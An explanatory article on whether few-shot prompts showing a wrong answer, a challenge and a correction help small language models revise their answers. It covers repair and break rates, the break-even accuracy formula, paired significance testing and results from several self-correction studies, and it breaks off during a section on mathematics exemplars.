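# Few-shot prompts that show a mistake and its correction: do they make small language models revise their answers?

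## What is an error-and-revision exemplar, and where did the idea come from?

An error-and-revision exemplar is a worked example in a language model's prompt that shows a wrong answer, usually a challenge to that answer, and then a corrected one. The prompt writer puts one or more of these before the real question, hoping the model will check its own answer in the same way and correct any mistake it finds. The exemplars can affect the model's output only as part of the text it continues, without changing its weights.

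The method appeals most to people who work with small models, meaning those with up to about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A small model can run on a single graphics card but makes more mistakes than a large one, and lengthening its prompt costs far less than training it further. There is little direct evidence on whether the longer prompt works. *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier research on self-correction relied heavily on outside evaluators and large proprietary models. No study seems to test the complete format of answer, challenge and revision on small models with proper controls. Researchers have instead tested several closely related methods, which differ in ways that affect what their results can show.

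### Prompts, written working and chat roles

A language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picking one, adding it to the passage and repeating. In few-shot prompting, the writer opens the prompt with a few solved cases of a task, called exemplars, and then adds a new case without its solution. For example, if the prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word alone, the model tends to continue with the French for it. The model picks up the task from the pattern, with no retraining, and also picks up the layout, length and tone of the exemplars. This is convenient in translation, but it complicates the study of self-correction because a model can reproduce the layout of a correction without correcting anything.

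An exemplar can show working as well as an answer. Researchers call the written working a chain of thought, and models solve many more arithmetic problems when they produce one. They can do so without exemplars. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Techniques to improve reliability*, reports that the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-3's score on a set of word problems from 18% to 79%. GPT-3 was the company's large model of 2020. Working also helps with revision, because a reader or a model can find the fault in a step such as "4 × 12 = 48, so 48 pencils are left", but has nothing to inspect in a bare "48".

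A base model, fresh from pretraining, only continues text. Given a question, it might continue with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests and suitable replies so that it answers the question. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gives SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-135M-Instruct as a matching base and instruction-tuned pair. Instruction-tuned models take input in a chat format in which every message has a role. The common roles in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* are "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model and "system" for standing directions, which usually come first. Special tokens separate the messages. These tokens differ between model families, and a model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones.

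Chat models read a conversation as one linear sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* explains, and have no built-in mechanism for telling speakers apart. Any difference in how a model treats a message marked "assistant" comes from training. A prompt writer can therefore present the exemplars as made-up earlier turns, with the wrong answer under the assistant role as if the model had just made that mistake itself. The exemplars can also appear as plain text inside one user message or in the system message. *Reflect* (2026), which has models check their replies against a list of principles, puts worked examples of critiques in the system message in one of its set-ups.

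The result of a revision depends heavily on what the prompt reveals about the first answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, gave the name intrinsic self-correction to revision that relies only on the model's own abilities, with no outside information on whether the first answer was right. With oracle feedback, by contrast, the experimenter consults the answer key and lets the model revise only if the first answer is wrong. This makes any method look better than it is, because right answers are never revised and so cannot get worse. Huang and colleagues also remark that someone who already has the answers has little reason to ask the model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) adds that a gain from outside feedback does not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

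A challenge such as "Are you sure?" amounts to oracle feedback if the experimenter sends it only after wrong answers, because it then reveals that the answer is wrong. If it follows every answer, it carries no information about any particular one. The exemplars do not violate the intrinsic condition, because the errors they reveal are in other problems.

### The exemplar formats

*LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) writes exemplars as tuples, in a notation that can describe most exemplars in the field. Let q be a question, a its correct answer with working, w a wrong answer with working, and r a rationale explaining what is wrong in w. An ordinary chain-of-thought exemplar is (q, a). Adding a wrong answer makes it (q, w, a), and adding the rationale as well makes it (q, w, r, a). A prompt is a series of such exemplars, eight in the paper's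 experiments, followed by an instruction.

Their own example is a word problem about the number of calories in a box of cookies. Each cookie has 20 calories, a bag holds 20 cookies, and a box holds 4 bags. The wrong answer calculates 400 calories for a bag and then divides by 4 to get 100. The right answer multiplies the 80 cookies in the box by 20 to get 1,600. A (q, w, a) exemplar gives both answers and leaves the model to work out the difference. A (q, w, r, a) exemplar adds a note between them explaining that the wrong answer divides where it should multiply.

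*Corrective In-Context Learning* (2025) applies the (q, w, a) format to classification. Each exemplar gives a text, the label the model predicted and the correct label. In its sample prompt, a question about the world's tallest mountain is followed by the predicted label, "entity", and then the correct one, "location".

*Error Reflection Prompting* (Li, Yraola and colleagues, 2025) uses (q, w, r, a) exemplars for grade-school mathematics, with a rationale that names the type of error before explaining it. In one exemplar, a server room starts with nine computers and gains five a day from Monday to Thursday. The wrong answer adds 9 and 5 to get 14. The rationale, labelled "Missed step", explains that this counts the computers added on only one of the four days. The correct answer is 29.

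The full dialogue format turns the exemplar into a conversation by adding a challenge, c, which questions the first answer. The format is then (q, w, c, r, a). The rationale is optional here too, and some writers go straight from the challenge to the corrected answer.

The letters don't show what the model has to do once the exemplars end. In Li and colleagues' illustration, the model gets a new question and writes a correct answer immediately, with no draft to revise, so the exemplars serve as warnings. Alazraki and colleagues tested this task, which they call solving, and also editing, in which the prompt supplies a wrong answer to a new question and the model has to correct it. *Corrective In-Context Learning* does something similar with labels by including the model's own first guess in the last item of the prompt. In the full dialogue format, the model writes a draft, is challenged and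 answers again. Higher accuracy on the solving task comes from a better first attempt, so it is not evidence of revision.

### A complete prompt

The table sets out a whole prompt in the dialogue format, with two exemplars and a real question. The problems are made up.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Solve each problem step by step. If someone asks you to check, go through the working again, and change the answer only if you find a mistake. |
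| First question (q) | A school buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils. The teachers hand out 30 pencils. How many are left? |
| Wrong answer (w) | 4 × 12 = 48. The answer is 48. |
| Challenge (c) | Are you sure? Check each step against the question. |
| Rationale (r) | The working stops at the number of pencils the school bought and leaves out the 30 that the teachers handed out. |
| Corrected answer (a) | 4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 30 = 18. The answer is 18. |
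| Second question (q) | A bus has 23 passengers. At the next stop 8 get off and 5 get on. How many passengers does it have now? |
| Right first answer (a) | 23 − 8 = 15, and 15 + 5 = 20. The answer is 20. |
| Challenge (c) | Are you sure? Check each step against the question. |
| Answer kept (a) | 8 people got off, which leaves 15, and 5 got on, which makes 20. Both steps match the question. The answer is 20. |
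| Real question | Mia's book has 120 pages. She reads 15 pages a day for 6 days. How many pages does she have left? |

For a chat model, the instruction would go in the system message, the questions and challenges in user messages, and the answers and rationale in assistant messages. The prompt ends after the real question, and the model writes a first answer. The test program then adds the same challenge, whatever that answer was, and the model writes a second answer.

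Suppose the model first writes 15 × 6 = 90 and answers 90, then after the challenge answers 30, which is correct. It may have detected the missing subtraction, solved the problem again from scratch, or copied the subtraction from the pencil exemplar, where the first answer also stopped one step short. The transcript could look identical in all three cases. Genuine revision is a change of answer that depends on the error being present and corrects it more often than a plain second attempt would. Reflective wording means phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", whether or not the model does any checking.

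Reflective wording can still have effects of its own. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), named after the classical figure of speech in which speakers correct themselves for effect, argues that a model has no internal module that fires on "wait", but that such words change the context and so make other lines of reasoning more likely to follow. If this is right, reflective wording could sometimes raise accuracy even when the model has detected no error.

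### From GPT-J to Self-Refine

One of the earliest prompts of this kind comes from a programming tutorial, *1+1=3. Wait, no, 1+1=2*. The tutorial is undated but was probably written in 2021. It uses GPT-J, an open base model with six billion parameters that was released in June 2021, and it refers to tweets from "last year" that seem to be from the summer of 2020.

The task was to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each exemplar has a line that begins "Initial Answer" and gives a sum with its total, and a line that begins "Double Checking", which repeats the total, judges it and gives the sum again. A script made about half of the initial totals wrong by adding or subtracting a random amount of up to 1,000. The second line reads "looks off by a bit" after a wrong total and "looks correct" after a right one. The author built prompts with one to about thirty exemplars, ran each on 100 new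 sums, and compared them with plain (q, a) prompts with the same exemplar sums but no checking. The self-checking prompts gave a lower average error and more exact answers. The best exact-match score was 16%.

That is 16 sums out of 100, at the most favourable of some thirty prompt lengths. The self-checking prompt also gave the model two attempts at each sum, while the plain prompt gave it one, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of checking from that of a second attempt. The author's tentative explanation does not require any checking either. Addition carries from right to left, but the model writes from left to right, so the leading digits of its first total are partly guesswork. On the second attempt, it has a complete first total to look back at. The tutorial is still more relevant than one would expect from its modest results, because it used a small model and a prompt very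 close to the full format. Its main limitation here is that GPT-J had no instruction tuning.

The idea appeared in December 2022 in *Constitutional AI*, a paper on harmful content from the AI company Anthropic. It describes a model that criticises its own reply to a harmful request and then rewrites it. The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision should go, or the other way round, so the researchers added exemplars, showing it a few critiques and revisions in a uniform layout. In samples from a model with 52 billion parameters, they found that the critiques often made inaccurate or overstated points, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the first replies. Apparently a poor critique can still lead to a better answer when the revision only has to move in a known direction. It would be rash to expect the same of arithmetic, where the revised answer has to be one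 particular number.

A few months later Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned critique and revision into a general procedure. One model does all the work, M in the formulas below, and it has three prompts: one for writing a first answer, one for giving feedback and one for refining. With x for the input, y for an answer, f for feedback and the sign ‖ for joining texts end to end, the steps are:

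$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, f_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, f_t)$$

The first line produces a draft. The second produces feedback on the latest draft. The third produces a new draft with every earlier draft and comment in view, so that the model can avoid repeating old mistakes. The last two steps alternate, at most four times, until the feedback contains a signal to stop or the output meets a criterion for the task. Each prompt has its own exemplars. In the notation above, these are (q, a) for generation, (q, w, r) for feedback, where r is the comments on the answer, and (q, w, r, a) for refinement.

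In the mathematics prompts, the model writes its solutions as short Python programs. For the feedback and refinement exemplars, Madaan and colleagues picked two training problems on which Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had failed, and wrote the explanation and the correct program by hand. In the problem they print, twenty dozen cups cost $1,200 less than half a dozen plates at $6,000 each, and the task is to find the price of one cup. The wrong program sets the price of a cup equal to the price of a plate. The feedback goes through the program block by block, marking the lines about plates "looks good" and stopping at the line about cups with "wrong!" and a reason. The corrected program subtracts $1,200 from the total price of the plates and divides by 240 cups, giving $145 per cup.

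Self-Refine improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, from dialogue to code, but mathematics was an exception. GPT-3.5 solved 64.1% of the grade-school problems both before and after refinement. It reached 68.9% when the answer key was used to decide which answers to refine. The refinement prompt evidently helped somewhat when an error was already known to exist, but the models had difficulty detecting errors. ChatGPT's feedback on the same problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The tests used large commercial models, except for a trial with Vicuna-13B, which mostly failed to follow the feedback and refinement prompts.

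### What the prompt writer has to decide

The wrong answers in exemplars can come from several sources, which differ in how closely they resemble the errors the model will make. Random shifts, as in the GPT-J prompt, are the easiest to produce, but they don't result from a faulty step, so an exemplar built on one cannot show how to find such a step. Li and colleagues used errors written by people, or written by GPT-4 and then slightly modified. An automatic version of their method prompts the model for plausible errors on a given question, then builds a wrong solution around them.

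Alazraki and colleagues preferred mistakes that a model had actually made. They ran older and weaker models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on training questions and kept the first complete answers whose final number was wrong. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a study of self-correction in Korean and English, uses student solutions from MathDial, a set of mathematics tutoring dialogues. It gives the model a student's solution up to the first error, adds a trigger word such as "wait" or "however", and has the model continue. This tests how the model continues someone else's faulty working, and the model is never shown a finished exemplar of a correction.

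The challenge can come from a user, as in the table, or from the model itself, partway through its working. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses the second form to build training data, following wrong steps with a phrase from a fixed list. Some of the phrases leave open whether there is a mistake, such as "Is everything correct? Let me double-check." Others state that there is one, such as "There is a mistake." User challenges differ in the same way. Huang and colleagues told some of their models to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", while the mathematics exemplar in Self-Refine introduces its feedback with "There is an error in the code above". The program in that exemplar is wrong, but the same sentence would be false after a correct program, and a model that accepted it would look for something to change.

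The prompt writer also has to decide whether some exemplars should keep a correct first answer, as the bus problem in the table does. About half of the exemplars in the GPT-J prompt did this. In the sample prompt in *Corrective In-Context Learning*, four of the eight predicted labels are already correct and are mixed in with the wrong ones. In the grade-school exemplars of Li and colleagues, every first answer is wrong, and Madaan and colleagues chose their two mathematics problems because a model had failed on them. If every exemplar ends in a changed answer, the simplest pattern a model could learn from the prompt is to change the answer. Exemplars that keep the answer are meant to prevent this, but they take up space that could hold more errors, and a small model's prompt may have little room.

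Finally, the whole sequence can run in one pass or over several turns. GPT-J wrote its initial answer and its double check in a single stretch of text, and the script took the last number. Huang and colleagues, following earlier work, used separate calls to the model for the answer, a review of it, and a new answer based on the review. One round of correction therefore takes three calls, and two rounds take five. In a single pass, the exemplars come before both the first answer and the revision, so a model that follows them faithfully might write a wrong first answer because the exemplars start with one. With separate calls, the experimenter can collect the first answer under an ordinary prompt and add the exemplars only for the revision.

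Some models correct themselves within a single reply without any exemplars. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested models with 7 to 671 billion parameters by planting errors in their working, and every model recovered at least some of the time. Some of them were not advertised as reasoning models, meaning models that learn in training to write long working, often with checks and restarts, before they answer. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, has been so effective at producing self-correction because strong models already had the ability in latent form.

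As of 2026, reasoning models learn during training to check their own answers, through methods such as the one in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It is still unclear what exemplars can do for a small instruction-tuned model without this training.

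## How do you tell whether a second answer improved on the first?

Studies of revision usually report accuracy before and after, but the difference shows only the net effect of wrong answers becoming right and right answers becoming wrong. Two rates measure these changes separately. The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong first answers that become right, and the break rate, b, is the share of right first answers that become wrong. To measure them, an experimenter has to score both answers to every question by the same rule and keep the results for each question.

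### Repairs, breaks and the break-even point

Let A be the share of questions that the model gets right the first time. A share 1 − b of those right answers survives revision, which contributes A(1 − b) to the second accuracy. The wrong answers make up 1 − A of the total, and the model repairs a share r of them. The second accuracy is therefore

$$A_2 = A(1-b) + (1-A)\,r$$

Subtracting A gives the change:

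$$A_2 - A = (1-A)\,r - A\,b$$

Revision pays only if the repairs, (1 − A)r, outweigh the breaks, Ab. Solving for A turns this into a condition on the first accuracy:

$$A < \frac{r}{r+b}$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even point. If a model repairs 10% of its wrong answers and breaks 10% of its right ones, the break-even point is 50%. If it starts with 40 right answers out of 100, it breaks 4 and repairs 6, and ends with 42. If it starts with 80, it breaks 8 and repairs 2, and ends with 74. The rates are the same in both cases, but in the second the model has twice as many right answers to lose and a third as many wrong ones to repair.

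Reitich (2026) writes the same condition as a ratio in *Correction and Corruption*. The repair rate has to exceed the break rate multiplied by A/(1 − A), where A is the accuracy of the first answers. This multiplier is 3 when A is 75% and 19 when A is 95%. At 95%, a model that repaired all its errors would still lose accuracy if it broke more than one in 19 of its right answers.

This seems to favour small models, which get fewer answers right at first and so have fewer correct ones to break, but only if their repair rate doesn't fall. Rates measured on one model can't be assumed for another. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, more in setting up a problem than in arithmetic, and that these are harder to repair. The rates also depend on what else is in the prompt. When Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that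 already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them. With material from a second model added to the prompt, it broke 100.

A high repair rate doesn't by itself show improvement, because the second attempt can also break right answers. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again while shown a worked solution from a Mistral model. It repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 of 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. This is help from another model rather than self-correction, but repairs and breaks affect accuracy the same way in both. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* found that some trained methods corrected themselves often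 but still ended with lower accuracy than methods that did so less.

Repairs also occur without any checking. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, then draws a second answer in the same way, independently of the first. The chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is (1 − p)p, which equals the chance of the reverse, p(1 − p). Over a whole benchmark, the model would produce as many repairs as breaks on average, so its accuracy would not change. A successful correction is therefore weak evidence of checking, and even a net gain in accuracy needs further controls.

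### What small models do when asked again

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published the fullest decomposition of this kind in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Their "confidence level" is the share of right answers that a model keeps, or 1 − b, and their "critique score" is the repair rate. They tested eleven chat models, five of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The revision prompt asked the question again, with no exemplars and no challenge to the first answer. They sampled ten pairs of answers per question from the open models, which makes the rates steadier than those from a single run.

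The table gives their results for the five small models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. The break rates and break-even points follow from their published figures.

| Model | First accuracy | Break rate | Repair rate | Break-even point | Second accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 84% | 78.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1% | 9.1% | 11.0% | 55% | 51.1% |
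| DeepSeek 7B | 61.2% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 58% | 60.9% |
| GLM4 9B | 64.9% | 12.1% | 19.0% | 61% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.9% | 0.6% | 14.5% | 96% | 92.4% |

Only Llama 3 8B was much more accurate on its second answers than on its first. GLM4 corrected wrong answers at more than three times DeepSeek's rate but still lost more accuracy than DeepSeek, because it also changed more right answers to wrong ones. Qwen2.5's accuracy started very high and rose slightly, since it almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

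Yang and colleagues then tried to change the two rates, using Llama 3 8B. On GSM8K, the prompt "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again" raised the repair rate only from 44.9% to 47.9%, but it raised the break rate from 8.3% to 22.3%. With a first accuracy of 71.0%, the formula gives a second accuracy of about 69%, nine points below the result of asking the question again without comment.

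They also tested exemplars in a format close to the full dialogue. Each prompt had four exemplars, some showing the model correcting a wrong answer and the others showing it keeping a right one. Both the repair rate and the break rate rose as more of the exemplars showed corrections. With two of each kind, the model behaved much as it did with no exemplars. This is only one model, but the result suggests that exemplars may shift how often a model changes its answers without making it any better at identifying which ones to change.

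Asking for more rounds of revision doesn't escape the accounting. In a follow-up, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assumed that both rates stay constant from round to round and that the model sees only its latest answer. Under those assumptions, accuracy after t rounds is

$$A_t = U - (1-b-r)^t\,(U - A_0), \qquad U = \frac{r}{r+b}$$

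where A₀ is the first accuracy. The limit U is the break-even point again. Repeated revision draws accuracy towards it from either side, so a model that starts above it gets steadily worse. For Llama 3 8B in the table, one round gives 78%, two would give about 81%, and no number of rounds would pass 84%. The predicted curves matched measured ones closely over five rounds on eight models. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) describes much the same plateau: accuracy rarely climbed clearly after the first round or two, and a model might fix a mistake in round one only to introduce another in round three.

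### Could chance explain the difference?

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems. If a set of exemplars leads a model to correct 60 wrong answers and change 40 right answers to wrong ones, the net gain is 20 problems, or 1.5 percentage points.

The standard way to judge such a gain is McNemar's test, which compares two sets of results on the same questions. It sets aside the 1,219 problems whose score did not change. If revision made no difference to accuracy overall, each of the other 100 would be as likely to be a break as a repair, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

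$$z = \frac{60-40}{\sqrt{60+40}} = 2.0$$

A difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 4.6% of the time. An exact coin-toss calculation gives 5.7%. The usual 5% threshold lies between these two figures, so the result is borderline. A 95% interval for the gain runs from roughly zero to 3 points. An experimenter who tried twenty sets of exemplars would expect about one of them to give a result like this even if none worked, and could then report only that one.

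The same gain of 20 problems would be much weaker evidence if it came from 260 repairs and 240 breaks. Then z is only 0.9, and chance would produce a difference that large more than a third of the time. It is also a mistake to ignore the pairing by treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions. At an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error of the difference would then be 1.8 points, which is larger than the gain, and the result of 60 repairs and 40 breaks would look like chance.

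Readers cannot run the paired test if a paper reports only the two accuracies. Reitich works through a case from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 on GSM8K to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. Only 9 first answers were wrong, so the model made between 0 and 9 repairs and between 8 and 17 breaks. With 8 breaks and no repairs, the exact test gives a probability of 0.8%. With 17 breaks and 9 repairs, it gives 17%. The published fall of four points could therefore be strong or rather weak evidence of harm, depending on the numbers of repairs and breaks, which readers cannot work out from the totals.

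A very small experiment from August 2026 illustrates these quantities. In *Self-refinement*, one of a series of blog posts on building a small reasoning model, tingerwu (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B-Base answer 64 mathematics problems, critique each answer and then revise it. The experiment is only an illustration. The model has 0.6 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, and the prompts contained no exemplars.

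The model got 6 problems right at first and 8 after revision. It repaired 4 of its 58 wrong answers, a rate of 7%, and broke 2 of its 6 right ones, a rate of 33%. Accuracy still rose because the model had so few right answers to break. At these rates, revision raises accuracy only if the first accuracy is below 17%, and here it was 9%. To estimate the uncertainty, tingerwu used a paired bootstrap, which redraws the set of problems at random many times and recomputes the gain each time. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 10.9, so the result is compatible with no effect or a harmful one.

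Reading the answers weakens the case further. In one problem, the task was to find the probability that five tiles marked X or O would spell XOXOX. The first answer contained the correct 1/10 but not in the required box, and the scoring program read it as 10. The model approved the answer in its critique and boxed it in its revision, which counted as a repair. In one of the two breaks, the model had correctly answered that 252 has 12 even divisors. Its critique then listed 21 and 63 as even and arrived at 13, which the model gave as its revised answer.

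The largest change was in formatting. The number of answers in the required format rose from 2 to 20, though 26 revisions contained no answer that the program could extract. Only two more answers were correct, one of them counted as correct because it was boxed, so judging the outputs by their format would have greatly overstated the improvement. The critiques and revisions together used 45,508 tokens, about 700 per problem.

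### Unfair comparisons

An experimenter can count repairs and breaks correctly, test the difference between them, and still overstate how much revision helps. Huang and colleagues traced several well-known gains to how earlier studies set up the comparison.

Oracle feedback, which uses the answer key to decide which answers the model should revise, distorts the result most because it sets b to zero. The change becomes (1 − A)r, which can't be negative, so even a model that answered again at random would seem to improve. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself, its accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key but fell to 38.1% after one round without it. Guessing helps on multiple-choice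 questions because each rejected choice leaves fewer options. In the theory of Yang and colleagues, a model with an oracle eventually reaches 100% as long as it has any chance of repairing an answer.

Even without an oracle, revision can raise a score because the first prompt was weak. One task in Self-Refine asked for a sentence containing a given set of words. Revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 over seven calls to the model. Huang and colleagues noticed that the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they gave the model the full instructions at the start, it scored 81.8 in a single call, and revising those answers lowered the score to 75.1. The original gain had largely come from instructions that the first prompt left out.

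This mistake is easy to make with error-and-revision exemplars because each one contains a correct worked solution. If the model first answers without exemplars and then revises after seeing eight, the eight correct solutions could improve the second answer even if the errors and challenges add nothing. A fairer first prompt would contain the same eight questions with their correct solutions.

Revision also takes more computation than answering once, so a fair baseline gets the same number of attempts. Huang and colleagues compared multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, with a majority vote over separate answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer, 83.0% with debate using nine responses, and 88.2% with a vote over nine responses. A vote over only three responses scored 82.5%, nearly as high as debate. When exemplars are long, matching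 the number of calls may not be enough for a fair comparison, since every call has to process the whole prompt.

### Do recent studies pass the survey's checklist?

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, extended this criticism to the wider literature. They found that even Self-Refine's exemplars for first answers sometimes didn't match the task, for instance because they had wrong labels, while its exemplars for revision were sound. In studies of harmful content, the first prompt often didn't ask the model to avoid harm, so a revision prompt that did ask could easily improve the answer. They concluded from work published up to May 2024 that nobody had shown reliable self-correction from a prompted model's own feedback on general tasks, except where checking is much easier than answering, such as when the answer is a list whose items the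 model can verify one at a time.

The survey turned the criticism into a checklist that depends on what a study claims. To show that a model can improve its own answers unaided, a study must use no oracle or other outside information and must start from the best first answers the model can give. To show that revision beats other methods, a study must compare it with strong baselines at similar computational cost. The survey also recommends measuring directly how well the model detects errors. A study that reports a negative result must have used a strong revision prompt, so a failure with two badly chosen exemplars would be weak evidence against the method. The checklist omits break rates and significance tests, so a study could meet every requirement with a gain that was due to chance.

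*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, from June 2026, meets much of this standard and goes beyond it in places. It tested large models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, without exemplars or an oracle. It used McNemar's test and reports all four combinations of right and wrong before and after revision. On 400 multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 51 wrong answers and replaced 53 right answers with wrong ones. Its accuracy fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%, so from accuracy alone, the model would appear to have barely changed its answers. The paper gives the 53 as 13.25% of all questions, and a reader has to divide by the first accuracy to find that the model lost 38% of its right answers.

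The study is less convincing on its first prompts. Its researchers checked that the revision prompts added no new information about the task. But on the open-answer reasoning questions, the first prompt describes the model as "a precise short-answer engine" and requires an exact short string, while the later prompts require a critique and then reasoning before the final answer. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.3% to 47.0% on these questions. Some of that rise may have come from the model writing out its working for the first time, which a better first prompt would have allowed at once. The study also has no voting baseline and leaves sampling methods to future work, so its gains can't show that revision was the best use of the extra calls.

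The two studies by Yang and colleagues largely avoid the problem with first prompts because their standard revision prompt only repeats the question. They used an oracle in one experiment, to confirm that accuracy then climbs to 100%, and kept it out of their main results. They don't compare revision with voting, though they sampled ten first answers per question and could have computed a vote with little extra computation. Reitich reports full paired counts and scores both answers by the same rule, but also compares the result of an extra call only with the first answer. tingerwu withheld the correct answers until the model had finished writing, and compared the revisions only with the first answers. All of these studies can therefore support claims about what revision does to a first answer, but none of them tested whether it beats spending the same computation on more first answers.

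## Do exemplars that contain mistakes raise accuracy?

The most direct test on small models found that exemplars that contain mistakes usually made the answers worse. Larger models have done better with them, mostly in mathematics. How much better depends on the baseline and on whether the model has to repair an answer or write a new one. None of the tests used the complete dialogue of answer, challenge and revision.

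### Corrected labels in text classification

Mario Sanz-Guerrero and Katharina von der Wense tested this on small models in *Corrective In-Context Learning*, a paper they presented in May 2025 at a workshop for negative results in language processing. The models sorted short texts into 2 to 14 classes, such as positive and negative reviews or news topics. The study covered 17 datasets and four models: GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

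For each test text, the model first predicted a label from an ordinary prompt with eight correctly labelled exemplars. It then predicted a label for each of those eight texts, with the other seven as exemplars. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense put these eight predictions next to the correct labels in a second, corrective prompt, which also included the model's first prediction for the test text. The model then labelled the test text again.

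The design avoids two of the unfair comparisons described earlier. The model revised every answer, so the answer key did not determine which answers were revised. The first prompt contained the same eight texts and correct labels as the second, so the revision did not benefit from extra solved cases.

The experiment varied how many of the eight exemplars corrected a mistake, from none to all. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets, averaged over five random selections of exemplars. Macro-F1 scores each class separately and averages the results, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

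| Share of exemplars that correct a mistake | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews (2 classes), ordinary prompt | 93.2 | 92.0 | 93.5 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Customer reviews, corrective prompt | 93.2 | 91.8 | 83.6 | 55.7 | 8.0 |
| DBpedia (14 classes), ordinary prompt | 85.6 | 84.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 78.8 |
| DBpedia, corrective prompt | 85.6 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 86.6 | 12.8 |

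When no exemplar contained a correction, the models almost always repeated their first label. Across all models and datasets, the corrective prompt did significantly worse than the ordinary one once a quarter of the exemplars were corrections (p = 0.004). The gap was far larger when all the exemplars were corrections.

The score of 8.0 on customer reviews is far below the 50 or so that guessing would give. A model can score that low on a two-class task only if its answers contain information about the right label but are reversed. If a model changes every answer on such a task, its repair rate and break rate are both 100%, and the formula gives a second accuracy of 1 − A. For a first score of 91.1, that is about 9, close to the measured 8.0. (These scores are macro-F1, which is similar to accuracy on a balanced dataset like this one.) Llama had apparently learned from the exemplars to switch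 the label regardless of the text.

The fall could also have come from the choice of texts. Exemplars that correct a mistake necessarily use texts that the model finds hard, and hard texts might make poor exemplars. The ordinary prompt controls for this, because it used the same hard texts with their correct labels but without the model's predictions. Its scores varied little as the share of hard texts rose (p = 0.02, above the study's 1% threshold). Most of the harm therefore came from showing the predictions with their corrections.

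According to the paper's summary, the corrective prompt "consistently underperforms" the ordinary one, but the detailed scores are less uniform. On DBpedia, Llama gained 5 points when six of the eight exemplars were corrections, and its score collapsed only when all eight were. When half the exemplars were corrections, Qwen2.5 scored higher with the corrective prompt on 11 of the 17 datasets, but a large loss on another left its average almost unchanged. Mixed exemplars therefore did some models little harm on average, while using only corrections severely reduced accuracy. The exemplars that Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B had a similar effect in mathematics.

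The result may not hold for the instruction-tuned models that most people use. GPT-J is a base model, and the other three seem to be too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense do not state which versions of those three they used, but they give the plain model names, and their prompts contain only lines beginning "Text" and "Label", with no instructions or chat format. A model trained to follow instructions, and told to change an answer only if it finds a mistake, might switch labels less readily.

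The exemplars also showed no intermediate steps for the model to check, and the paper suggests that corrections might be more useful in multi-step reasoning tasks. A larger model did not seem to help, since preliminary trials with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

### Wrong and right working in mathematics

In mathematics, an exemplar can show the faulty step as well as the wrong answer. Chia and colleagues tried this in 2023 and called it contrastive chain-of-thought. According to Alazraki and colleagues, this method shuffled the numbers and equations in a correct solution, which produced incoherent working rather than the kind of mistake a model would make. *CRITIC* (2023) used exemplars to get models to check their answers with outside tools and then correct them. The tools supplied information about the answer, so any gain can't be credited to the exemplars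 alone.

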